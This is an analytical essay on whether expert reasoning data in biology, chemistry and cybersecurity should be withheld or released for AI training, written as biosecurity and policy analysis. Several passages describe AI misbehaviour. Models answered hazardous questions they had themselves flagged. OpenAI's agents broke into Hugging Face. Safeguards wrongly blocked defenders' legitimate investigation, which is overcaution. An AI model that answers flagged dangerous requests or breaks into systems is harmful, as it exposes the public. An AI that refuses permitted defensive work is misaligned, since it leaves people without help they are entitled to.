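# Dual-use hazards of expert reasoning data in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

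## What expert reasoning data is and how a model learns from it

Expert reasoning data is a record of how a specialist solves or judges a problem. It may be an answer with its steps written out, a set of marks on someone else's answer, or a list of points that a good answer must contain. AI developers and governments pay scientists, engineers and other professionals for such records to train AI systems and check their output. In most fields, the main worries are cost and quality. In biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, misuse is also a worry, because a record that helps a model explain a failed experiment or a software flaw might also help it assist someone in building a weapon or breaking into a computer system. People disagree about whether to withhold such data, publish it, or set access conditions for each record according to its hazard.

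Expert reasoning data includes what experts write about a problem but excludes raw scientific measurements, such as gene sequences. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), nobody can identify in advance which biological data points to remove to block a model's risky predictions while keeping its beneficial ones. With expert reasoning data, a specialist can at least read a worked solution and form a view of its danger.

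### The records an expert can leave

A failed PCR is a harmless example. PCR (polymerase chain reaction) is a routine method for copying a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to see. A tube holds the sample, an enzyme that copies DNA, and primers, which are short strands that attach at either end of the target. A machine repeatedly heats and cools the mixture. If the copying works, a band appears on a slab of gel.

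Suppose a student tests pond water for a rare snail's DNA to find out whether the snail lives there. The pond sample gives no band. A positive control, a tube with known snail DNA and the same primers, gives a clear one. The student then adds some of the known DNA to the pond sample and runs it again, but still gets no band. What went wrong, and what should the student do next?

*A qPCR assay for the rapid and specific detection of Shining ram's-horn snail* reports this problem in two samples from an English nature reserve. Something blocked the reaction completely, and the samples had to be cleaned and retested. *Dietary DNA Metabarcoding From Animal Fecal Samples* sets out the standard order of diagnosis. If the positive control works, the problem may be degraded DNA or an inhibitor, a substance in the sample that stops the enzyme. If known DNA added to the sample also fails to amplify,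 the cause is an inhibitor. An expert could record the case in any of the following ways.

| Record | What it contains for the failed PCR |
|---|---|
| Final answer | Something in the pond water is blocking the enzyme. Dilute the sample tenfold and repeat. |
| Worked solution | The positive control gave a band, so the reagents, primers and machine are fine and the fault lies in the sample. DNA that copied well on its own did not copy inside the pond sample, so the sample contains an inhibitor. Dilute or purify it, then repeat with and without the added DNA. |
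| Step labels | On a model's attempt: "The positive control worked, so the reagents are good" (positive). "The pond sample gave no band" (neutral). "So the pond holds no snail DNA" (negative; the labeller stops here). |
| Critique of a wrong answer | Wrong answer: "The primers are not attaching. Lower the annealing temperature." Critique: the control had the same primers at the same temperature, and it worked. |
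| Rubric | Names an inhibitor as the cause (weight 1.0). Cites the added-DNA test as evidence (0.7). Recommends diluting or purifying (0.7). Avoids the claim that the pond has no snails (0.9). |
| Verdict or severity rating | Verdict on the annealing answer: incorrect. Severity of the question if misused: none. |

The final answer contains the least information of these records and helps the student only with this one tube. The worked solution also rules out the other causes, and that reasoning applies to the next blank gel, whatever the sample. It can also include a warning. *Detection of the amoeba Entamoeba gingivalis in periodontal pockets*, which used the same added-DNA test on dental samples, noted that an inhibited sample does not show whether the target was present. The student's blank gel is therefore no evidence that the pond lacks snails, so the third step in the model's attempt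 gets a negative label.

The wrong answer in the table would be good advice in a different case. *Exponential Megapriming PCR (EMP) Cloning* describes varying the annealing temperature (the temperature at which the primers attach) as a general way to troubleshoot PCR, with a lower setting when there is little product. The writer of a critique has to explain why this advice fails here, which requires noticing the control.

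A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for finance and law, experts gave each criterion a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for things a good answer should not contain. An independent expert then reviewed each rubric, and the experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria. Experts can also give severity ratings, which concern the question and what someone might do with it. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, and CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards, used these ratings in DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with ambiguous uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models' severity ratings differed significantly from the experts', and models mostly answered even the questions they had flagged.

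### Why oversight research wants them

Someone who has never run a PCR has no way to choose between the inhibitor answer and the annealing answer, because both are fluent, use the right vocabulary and end in a practical remedy. A model trained on that person's approval can learn to sound right whether or not it is. To address this problem, researchers collect expert records called oversight data, which people or models can use to check, grade or monitor an AI system's output. Researchers can also use the data to test a supervision method, by comparing the verdict a non-expert reaches with the method's help against a verdict they have reason to trust.

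Mathematics and programming depend less on experts, because a program can compare an answer with the correct number or run code against tests. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProfBench* that few other tasks allow such a check, and that scientific questions allow it only where there is a single correct answer. Using another model as the grader does not remove the need for experts. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse risks, criticises existing automated judges for relying on superficial features of the wording because they lack domain expertise.

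### From PRM800K to the market of 2026

The best-known early collection of step labels, PRM800K, came from mathematics. It holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. An earlier paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), compared feedback on every step with feedback on the final answer alone, using grade-school problems, and found similar final performance. OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. To create PRM800K for that study, people marked the steps of solutions written by a version of GPT-4.

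Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct but did not, and negative otherwise. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one path to it.

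The team also chose to show the labellers "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current grader rated highly although their final answers were wrong, so each contained at least one mistake that the grader had missed. In a smaller simulation, where a large model replaced the human labellers, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform labelling.

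OpenAI used the labels to train a grader, which then picked the best of many candidate solutions. With this grader, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 60 questions from a school chemistry examination, the same grader, trained on steps in mathematics, picked a correct answer 80.0% of the time, against 68.9% for a grader trained on final answers. The test was small, but it suggests that labels from a harmless subject can improve judgement in a neighbouring one. Competition mathematics has no obvious hazard, and OpenAI published the whole dataset with its labelling instructions.

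Step labels are expensive. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) described expert annotation as difficult to scale and aimed to automate it. Mathematics suits automation because a program can check a solution's final answer. A program can't check an explanation of why a PCR failed in the same way, so developers still pay for human judgement in fields like biology.

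By 2026 AI laboratories were buying expert reasoning data on a large scale. On 10 November Mercor, a former hiring platform that now supplies experts to these laboratories, announced a $750 million funding round at a $20 billion valuation (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026). Its experts write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model answer wrongly, and then correct the answer. Mercor says average pay is $111 an hour, and its chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (what doctors and lawyers earn from training AI), published by the Swedish business site Dagens PS. A competitor, Alignerr, pays chemists with doctorates up to $200 an hour, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan.

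ProfBench shows how much expert time this kind of data takes. Its 38 annotators, some of them chemists and physicists with doctorates, wrote 80 tasks of the kind a professional might hand to a junior colleague. For each task they wrote roughly 15 to 60 criteria and justified each one, then marked three models' answers yes or no on every criterion with a brief reason. Reviewers sent back 41.4% of the criteria for improvement at some stage. One task took an annotator 10 to 20 hours, so at Mercor's average rate 80 such tasks would cost roughly $90,000 to $180,000, excluding reviewers' pay. When two more experts re-marked a portion of the answers, agreement reached 0.912 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues kept half the data private so that future models could not train on it.

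Some of this work is being automated. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three financial analysts compared automatically generated rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and each preferred the automatic ones overall. However, two of the three had no significant preference on one set of questions, and a different pair had none on another set. The result may not carry over to most laboratory specialities, because they have far less public material than finance.

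### Fine-tuning, graders and reading

A stored record affects a model only when someone connects the two, and there are three common ways to do so.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The developer feeds in the question about the blank gel and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the expert's worked solution becomes a more likely continuation. After enough such examples the model tends to produce similar reasoning for new questions. The method needs the text of the solutions, so final answers alone give it little to work with. (How far this raises a model's skill at dangerous tasks is a matter for experiment.)

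Reinforcement learning works from scores. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A grader can be a program, a person or another model, and developers can use it again on answers that no expert has ever seen. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the simplest formula for turning a rubric into a score:

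r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The weights in the PCR rubric follow their scheme and total 3.3. The annealing answer meets only one criterion, by making no claim about snails, so it scores 0.9/3.3, or 0.27. An answer that names the inhibitor and recommends dilution but cites no evidence scores 2.6/3.3, or 0.79. In their experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a judge model scored them all. A variant in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score did best.

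The same team compared this method with fine-tuning. They trained a small model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 other prompts. The table gives the scores.

| Training method | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, rubrics by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
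| Reinforcement learning, rubrics by human experts | 34.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rubrics by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

The comparison somewhat favors rubrics because HealthBench also scores by rubric. But in a separate experiment, rubric training in science also improved scores on a multiple-choice test, which is graded without a rubric. The last row matters most for decisions about release. A model given reference answers wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own, so anyone with good answers can turn them into a grader. It is less clear how much dangerous skill a model can learn from a grader alone.

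The simplest way for a model to use a record is to read it. Someone puts the record in the model's prompt, or a search tool fetches it, and the model uses it without any change to its parameters. Gunjal and colleagues tested this with models acting as judges, which had to tell a practitioner-approved medical answer from an altered version. Judges of every size chose correctly more often with the rubric in the prompt, and the smallest improved most.

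The routes differ in how far the data's owner can undo its use. Deleting the file stops a model from consulting it while answering, unless someone has made a copy. After training, the data's effect remains in the model's parameters. If the trained model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and retrain its parameters, the owner cannot recall it. Open-weight models also let outsiders do the training themselves, so anyone who obtains the records can attempt all three routes.

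### Dual use, uplift and hazard

Dual use means usable for both legitimate and harmful ends. FedScoop quotes a Scale researcher saying that in protein synthesis, the same process could yield a good material or a bad one. Nearly every laboratory method, including PCR, is dual use in some sense, so the label alone doesn't indicate the degree of risk. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, therefore measures how much an answer reduces the remaining effort a user would need for unauthorised misuse.

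Model uplift is the gain in a model's skill at a task from added data or training. Human uplift is the gain in what a person can do with a model, compared with the best alternative open to that person. If fine-tuning on a thousand PCR diagnoses raises a model's test score by twenty points, that gain is model uplift, but a student with an experienced technician in the next room may gain nothing from the improved model. Measured human uplift therefore depends on the alternative used for comparison. A study by Scale AI and its partners, for instance, compared novices who had a model with novices limited to internet search.

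Much of the advice on PCR is in print. *A protocol for characterization of extremely preterm infant gut microbiota* recommends a tenfold dilution when inhibitors block the reaction, and *Protocol for marker-free genome editing in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* has a troubleshooting list that covers missing and expired reagents. Experts also have tacit knowledge, which is practical skill they seldom write down, such as how a healthy culture looks or which step of a procedure usually goes wrong. When a company pays a specialist to explain every step of a diagnosis, some of this knowledge becomes text. Researchers have already built tests of tacit knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes one with 322 questions on practical laboratory work, which 57 virologists helped to write.

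An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Truth matters because a wrong procedure mostly wastes an attacker's time. So the screening and review that make expert records good for oversight also make leaks of the hazardous ones more harmful.

### How biology, chemistry and cybersecurity differ

In biology and chemistry, harm requires somebody with materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out the instructions. AI Frontiers describes access to pathogens as a barrier that people must pass before they can begin to acquire the tacit skills of handling them. The two fields differ in how production scales, because a chemist has to make the whole quantity while some organisms multiply on their own.

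In cybersecurity, the text itself can be a weapon, because attack code is ready to run and can be copied for free. But the software's maker can patch the flaw the code exploits, which is a faster remedy than any in biology, and the attack then fails on every machine where the owner installs the patch. A record of one particular flaw therefore loses value over time, though more slowly where owners neglect to install patches, while the method the expert used to find the flaw remains useful.

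Defenders and attackers also do much of the same work. CyberDualEval splits each of its 430 cases into analysing a flaw, proving that it is real and building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A company's own security staff do the analysis and the proof every day.

Fields also differ in how much they need an expert's verdict. A program can run an exploit in a sealed test environment and check whether it works, and part of CyberDualEval comes with such environments. A developer can therefore get a reward signal for training a model on attacks without an expert to grade the answers. Checking a diagnosis of a failed PCR requires more lab work, and checking a long synthesis may take weeks. In these cases, the expert's written judgement substitutes for the experiment, which makes it more valuable to people who oversee models and probably harder for a malicious developer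 to replace.

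## The case for withholding hazardous expert data

People who would withhold hazardous expert data seldom object to open science as such. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, argued against publishing methods that could help someone start a pandemic, yet he also wanted researchers in some fields to post their plans publicly before they begin. He reserved confidential review for a small class of work whose plans might themselves be dangerous. Applied to expert reasoning data, the argument for withholding has four steps:

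1. Past biological weapons programmes lacked tacit knowledge more than they lacked materials or published science.
2. Expert reasoning data puts some of that knowledge into writing.
3. A model trained on the writing can pass it to anyone who asks.
4. Nobody can recall the data after release, or an open-weight model trained on it.

### How true information does harm

The vocabulary for this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which sorts such risks partly by the form in which information travels. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard needs no details, because knowing that something is possible can be enough for a capable developer. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that was already public, which saves an attacker from searching through countless possible methods. A template hazard comes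 from an example that others can imitate. The other two forms, signalling and evocation, matter less here because they concern what a message reveals about its sender and what feelings its wording stirs.

A single expert record can carry several of these hazards. A worked solution to a dangerous problem contains specifics, and its method is a template for the next problem. Step labels that mark an attempt as wrong shorten an attacker's search even if they never give the right answer. A list of questions with experts' severity ratings may contain no answers and still be an attention hazard, because it shows what specialists fear most. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports a loosely similar case, in which American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme.

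Bostrom catalogued harms without weighing them against benefits, and he warned that clumsy suppression can advertise an idea's value. Lewis and colleagues came closer to a rule for deciding what to withhold. They consider information highly hazardous only if it adds a lot to what is already widely available. When a harmful project needs several pieces of information, the hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish, and they note that this piece may be tacit knowledge of a technique. The risk also depends on who is likely to misuse the information. Sharing an easy insight adds little risk if the likely misusers are a few sophisticated adversaries, who would find it anyway, but it adds more if they are many unskilled ones, who might never find it alone.

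Lewis and colleagues also suggest that defenders can exploit the fact that scientific papers seldom convey tacit knowledge. Paid worked solutions erode that protection.

### What held past weapons programmes back

The historical evidence comes largely from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University who, with a colleague, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she reports that the Americans recruited from leading universities and still took about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons. At a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s, accomplished virologists needed about five years, even with training from weapons specialists from another site. Most of the equipment had civilian uses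 and could be bought. The skill was specific to each organism, so a team that failed with one and switched to another had to start again.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the usual example of a terrorist group that tried. Ouagrham-Gormley says the people in its biological programme had no relevant expertise, and the programme failed. Its chemical work went further. The cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on AI and biological weapons. The history therefore supports the first step better for biology than for chemistry.

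Even in biology, weapons programmes lacked more than know-how. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that management, organisation and social setting could stall a programme that had the necessary information and experts. Secrecy made this worse. A covert programme keeps its staff apart, so scientists may not know that a colleague has already solved their problem. It also promotes people for loyalty. South Africa's programme, for example, put a dentist in charge of one facility. Withholding data does not affect these obstacles, which would remain if the data leaked. However, a model with knowledge of every speciality might weaken one of them, because a person who consults it has less need of colleagues.

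Ouagrham-Gormley herself thinks that officials have exaggerated the threat. In 2008, a US commission predicted an attack, most likely biological, by 2013, but no such biological attack came. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015), a review of her book, traces the prediction to the view that such weapons are easy to make. Her history can support either side. If scarce know-how has protected the public, the danger has been smaller than officials feared, but the protection lasts only while the know-how stays scarce.

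### From one laboratory to everyone

Tacit knowledge normally spreads slowly, between people who work side by side for months, but a model can answer many users at once. In *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University argues that states have little use for a pandemic virus because they could not aim it and would have to vaccinate their own people against it. She worries more about small groups and lone actors, and thinks even minor barriers to data would hinder them. Pannu was discussing biological datasets, and would restrict only a narrow class of them, but small groups and lone actors would also benefit most from an expert's explanations.

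The fourth step, permanence, also means that one laboratory can decide for all the others. Esvelt observes that it takes only one well-meaning scientist to release a hazard irretrievably. Suppose twenty laboratories hold similar records, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging them safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is then 64%. A norm of withholding is meant to lower that figure, which one laboratory's good judgement would barely change.

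Esvelt applies the norm to public information too. He wrote after a team published work in which it had assembled a harmless virus related to a deadly one. Specialists already knew that such work was possible, he says, but news reports explained the implications to everyone else. He left citations out of his own paragraph on hazards that are already online, since each new link makes them easier to find. On this view, it is a weak defence to say that an expert only gathered public facts into one worked solution, because doing so saves somebody the search.

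### What a year of waiting is worth

A holder can release withheld data later but cannot withdraw data once it is released. To illustrate the value of keeping that option, suppose, with invented numbers, that a year's delay deprives researchers of 10 units of benefit, while releasing now might cause a loss of 1,000 units. Suppose also that a year of testing would be certain to reveal any danger in time to avert it. If p is the chance of the 1,000-unit loss, releasing now has an expected loss of 1,000p, compared with 10 for waiting. Waiting is therefore better when p exceeds 1%.

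Nobody knows p for a real dataset. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the newspaper that scientists have no consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. Lewis and colleagues treat such uncertainty as a reason for caution. In this example, wrongly releasing the data loses more than wrongly waiting. If p is 0.5%, waiting loses 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 5, a net loss of 5. If p is 5%, releasing without waiting avoids the loss of 10 but has an expected loss of 50, a net loss of 40.

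The calculation assumes that waiting reveals the danger, which is doubtful in biology. Steph Guerra of RAND, a US think tank, points out in The Irish Times that nobody can test the whole path to a weapon by having someone build one. Let d be the chance that the wait exposes a real danger, C the cost of the delay and L the loss. Waiting is then worthwhile only when p > C/(dL), a threshold that rises quickly as d falls.

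| Invented assumptions | Waiting pays if the chance of the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| One year's delay, testing certain to reveal the danger | 1% |
| One year's delay, 1-in-5 chance of revealing it | 5% |
| Same, with an even chance that someone else releases equivalent data anyway | 10% |
| Three years' delay, 1-in-5 chance over the whole period | 15% |

Secrecy can slow the research that would show how dangerous the withheld data is. Lewis and colleagues describe a team that reported a new bacterial toxin in 2013 but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. As a result, fewer groups could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Those who withhold data therefore need to let some outsiders examine it, or they may learn nothing by waiting.

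Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says waiting is most informative in cybersecurity, where a jump in a model's skill is easy to detect. Software makers can also use the time to patch flaws. In biology, the possible loss is larger, but a year of waiting may reveal little.

The harm from delay may also vary widely. If the withheld records would have helped someone catch a dangerous model, delay also carries a chance of catastrophe, and a figure of 10 badly understates the harm.

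### Whether developers should collect the data at all

Even careful custodians make mistakes. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* reports that in 2015 the United States discovered it had sent out a live pathogen instead of an inactivated one, in 575 shipments to eight countries over a decade. Files are easier to copy than vials, and some people conclude that it is safest not to record hazardous reasoning at all, even for safety work.

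Job advertisements brought this stricter view into the news in 2026. *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) reported on listings from Anthropic and OpenAI in January, and BBC coverage in March drew wider attention to them. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI offered up to $455,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. In *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Expert Amid Growing AI Safety Concerns*, Sim quoted the technology researcher and BBC presenter Stephanie Hare, who asked whether it is "ever safe" for AI systems to handle such information. Hare added that no treaty covers the work and that it happens out of public view.

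Hare raised a question without calling for a ban, but her doubt applies to collecting the data as much as to releasing it. The Jerusalem Post reported a related warning that efforts to harden a model may expose it to more weapons data during training and testing, even if its instructions forbid it to use the data. The duties in Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* include writing threat models. These accounts of how an attacker might proceed are themselves hazardous expert data.

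Developers reply that they must be able to recognise dangerous content in order to block it. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier, a program that sorts content automatically, which the company built with the US agency responsible for nuclear security. In preliminary tests, it separated worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy. That figure does not show how many of the errors were dangerous conversations it missed. Still, a physics student and a weapons builder may use much the same words, and it takes an expert to identify the differences.

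The reply justifies less data collection than it first seems to. A developer can block a whole topic with hardly any weapons expertise. Anthropic, for instance, redirects most biology and chemistry requests from its Fable model to an older model that the company considers safer in those fields. Expertise lets a developer block more narrowly, so that fewer legitimate users lose access. For that, experts may often need only to judge which requests are dangerous, without writing out solutions to the dangerous problems.

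Nuclear work also has a state agency that holds the secrets and employs people who understand them. Biology has no close equivalent in the United States, which ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. Ouagrham-Gormley complains that no authority remains to settle what is feasible. A company that wants biological advice must therefore gather more of it itself, which worries the stricter critics. Anthropic has kept recruiting, and by July it had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

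### How much know-how fits into words

The second step is the weakest. If tacit knowledge is by definition what experts cannot put into words, paying them to write will not capture it. Ouagrham-Gormley describes biologists who say their cells look happy but cannot explain what they mean. Experts may not even know they have such a skill. She also describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning to prepare a cell extract. He succeeded there but failed back home, perhaps because the water was different.

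Another of her stories, about laser research, suggests that some of the knowledge can be passed on by showing someone a detail, while the rest takes practice. During the Cold War, Soviet physicists reported measurements of sapphire quality so high that Western colleagues suspected them of inventing the results. The method involved hanging the crystal from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the physicists visited a British laboratory and showed that his group had greased the thread with oil from human skin, while the British used animal fat. The British then needed about a year of practice to match the results.

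An expert's worked solution could easily include the one-sentence fact about skin oil, but no record could contain the year of practice. The demonstration also showed the British that the result was possible, and writing can convey that too. This knowledge matches Bostrom's idea hazard, and Ouagrham-Gormley says scientists need the confidence it gives to keep trying through repeated failures.

Her own interviews also show that patient questioning can draw out more than an expert first offers. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could do his old work, and he said it would be easy. She then had him go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he remembered something else the terrorists would need to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. Companies that commission worked solutions similarly ask for a reason at every step. However, the scientist produced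 only a list of the skills required, which is much less than the skills themselves.

Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a machine could ever judge whether cells look healthy, but the evidence increasingly suggests otherwise. The Cognitive Revolution's host cites Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, as saying that leading models can troubleshoot laboratory experiments from a phone picture better, on average, than people with doctorates. The report is second-hand, and diagnosing a failed experiment is different from carrying out a successful one. It also doesn't answer her other objection, summarised by George Mason University (2024), that AI tools demand new expertise. A novice may therefore be unable to tell the tool's mistakes from his own, and only trials with real novices can settle how much that matters.

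The case for withholding is therefore strongest for records of how experts diagnose problems and for small tricks they never thought to publish, and weaker for anything that depends on manual skill. Cybersecurity requires hardly any manual skill. Experts work by typing, so a full record of a session can contain nearly everything the expert did. This makes the second step of the argument easiest to defend in cybersecurity, where Ouagrham-Gormley's history is least relevant.

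## The case for open release

People who favour open release argue that if the facts in a worked solution are already in any university library, withholding the solution barely hinders attackers and deprives honest researchers of it. Most of them were discussing software and AI models, and some of their arguments apply to expert records better than others.

### Counting only the added harm

The most careful version of the argument comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined the marginal risk of an open-weight model as the risk it adds to what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already allow. An open model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk. For a dataset, the same idea gives:

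marginal risk = risk if the record is public − risk if it is not

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps. The table applies them to an invented case in which a biologist answers a laboratory question with some potential for misuse, using only facts from standard textbooks.

| Step | Question | Answer for the textbook solution |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse it, and how? | A specialist who could have written it, or a beginner who could not |
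| Existing risk | What can that person do already? | Read the same textbooks, search the web or ask an existing model |
| Existing defences | What stands in the way now? | Controls on materials, the need for equipment and manual skill, the law |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What does the record add? | No new facts, but it saves the search and shows which facts belong together |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders respond to the addition? | Probably, since the existing defences do not rely on keeping the record secret |
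| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make these answers wrong? | The biologist may have added unpublished know-how without noticing |

The fourth step causes most of the disagreement. Suppose the biologist needed 20 hours to assemble the solution and a reader needs one hour. The record saves a trained attacker 19 hours on something he could have done anyway, but it gives a beginner a solution he might never have assembled himself. As Lewis and colleagues' rule implies, "it's all in the textbooks" is a good argument for release only when the attacker is trained.

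Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, makes a similar point about ProtocolQA, a biology test in which models look for errors that the designers added to public protocols. A person planning harm could read the correct protocol instead. By that reasoning, an expert's critique of a public method with errors added contributes almost nothing. But a correct protocol doesn't explain why a particular attempt failed. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that language models can help inexperienced people troubleshoot, and can substitute for tacit knowledge that once took decades to acquire.

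The marginal risk test does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws automatically, but considerable for making sexual images of people without their consent. They also found the risk analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier studies of misuse, though they noted that an incomplete analysis may still be right. This leaves open who bears the burden of proof. When evidence of added harm is missing, advocates of release see a reason to publish and advocates of withholding see a reason to wait. Kapoor and colleagues do not claim to settle this, because their framework leaves out the balance of risks and benefits, the downsides of keeping something closed, and unforeseen dangers.

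The baseline for comparison can also change over time. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools, and a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm follows later. A future model might learn more from the same file than current models do, or might learn nothing new from it. Judging releases one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If ten laboratories in turn each publish a record that adds a little to the last one, every release can pass the test even though the ten together add a lot.

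Advocates can answer that withholding the data leaves other routes to dangerous capabilities open, such as distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied answers contain little about either. If that is right, withholding the biology records blocks only one way of building such a model.

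### Publishing flaws so that defenders can act

Computer security has a tradition of full disclosure, in which researchers who find a flaw publish the details, sometimes with a working exploit, so that the software's maker has to fix it and users can protect themselves in the meantime. Many researchers now wait until a patch exists. The tradition extends to tools. Kapoor and colleagues mention Metasploit, a free framework for testing defences by attacking them, and fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it fails. Attackers and defenders have both used such tools for years.

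Kapoor and colleagues give two reasons why sharing should favour defence, even though an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them. Defenders can run the tools on their own software first, and they see far more of their own systems than an outsider does. Companies also pay hackers bounties for reporting flaws. However, the argument depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and using them.

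Most of the evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more consists of individual cases, and it is mixed. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Two years later, Anthropic described criminals who rush to exploit a flaw after its patch is released but before owners install it. One attacker appeared to scrape bug-bounty submissions to study his targets, and claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. In another breach, the attacker went from first access to bulk theft within hours. One company detected all of these cases, and nobody can compare them with the attacks that were prevented because someone published a flaw in time. Still, they suggest that AI has made attackers faster and that publication helps whichever side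 acts faster.

Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, its staff tried to use leading closed models to investigate. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the models' safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to open-weight models.

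More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made the general argument for open release in a letter in July 2026. They accepted that open-weight models carry real risks but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, saying the opposite was "at least as likely". The letter was about models, and its signatories did not call for releasing hazardous training data.

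The tradition of open disclosure supports releasing many cybersecurity records, especially worked solutions involving flaws that owners have already patched. It supports releasing much less in biology, where nobody can distribute a fix overnight. Advocates of open release reply that vaccines and diagnostic tests serve the same purpose as patches, and that scientists develop them faster when data is open.

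### What delay and refusal cost scientists

The COVID-19 pandemic is a test of that reply. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, Stephen Turner (2026) applies a recent proposal to it, under which data holders would sort biological data by hazard and restrict access to the most hazardous levels. He thinks its restrictions might have covered much of the early research on how changes in the virus affected its ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

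The proposal addressed this problem by recommending that expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. Turner admires the proposal but doubts that this would work at the start of an outbreak. In January 2020, a panel that might not yet have met would have had to decide about a virus of unknown importance. Outbreaks can move quickly. Anthropic cites the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a laboratory analysed the first 13 samples on 14 May. By 29 May there were more than 1,000 confirmed and suspected cases and over 200 deaths.

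Turner's question is a counterfactual, and he does not estimate how many days of delay the controls would have caused. It also concerns measurements of a new virus, for which there was no substitute. Expert reasoning data would usually be less urgent, because people can learn a method from an older worked solution or from someone else who knows it. It can be urgent in an outbreak, for example, when many laboratories run PCR tests for the first time and need to know why a test has failed. Records that explain such failures carry little hazard, though, and few people would restrict them.

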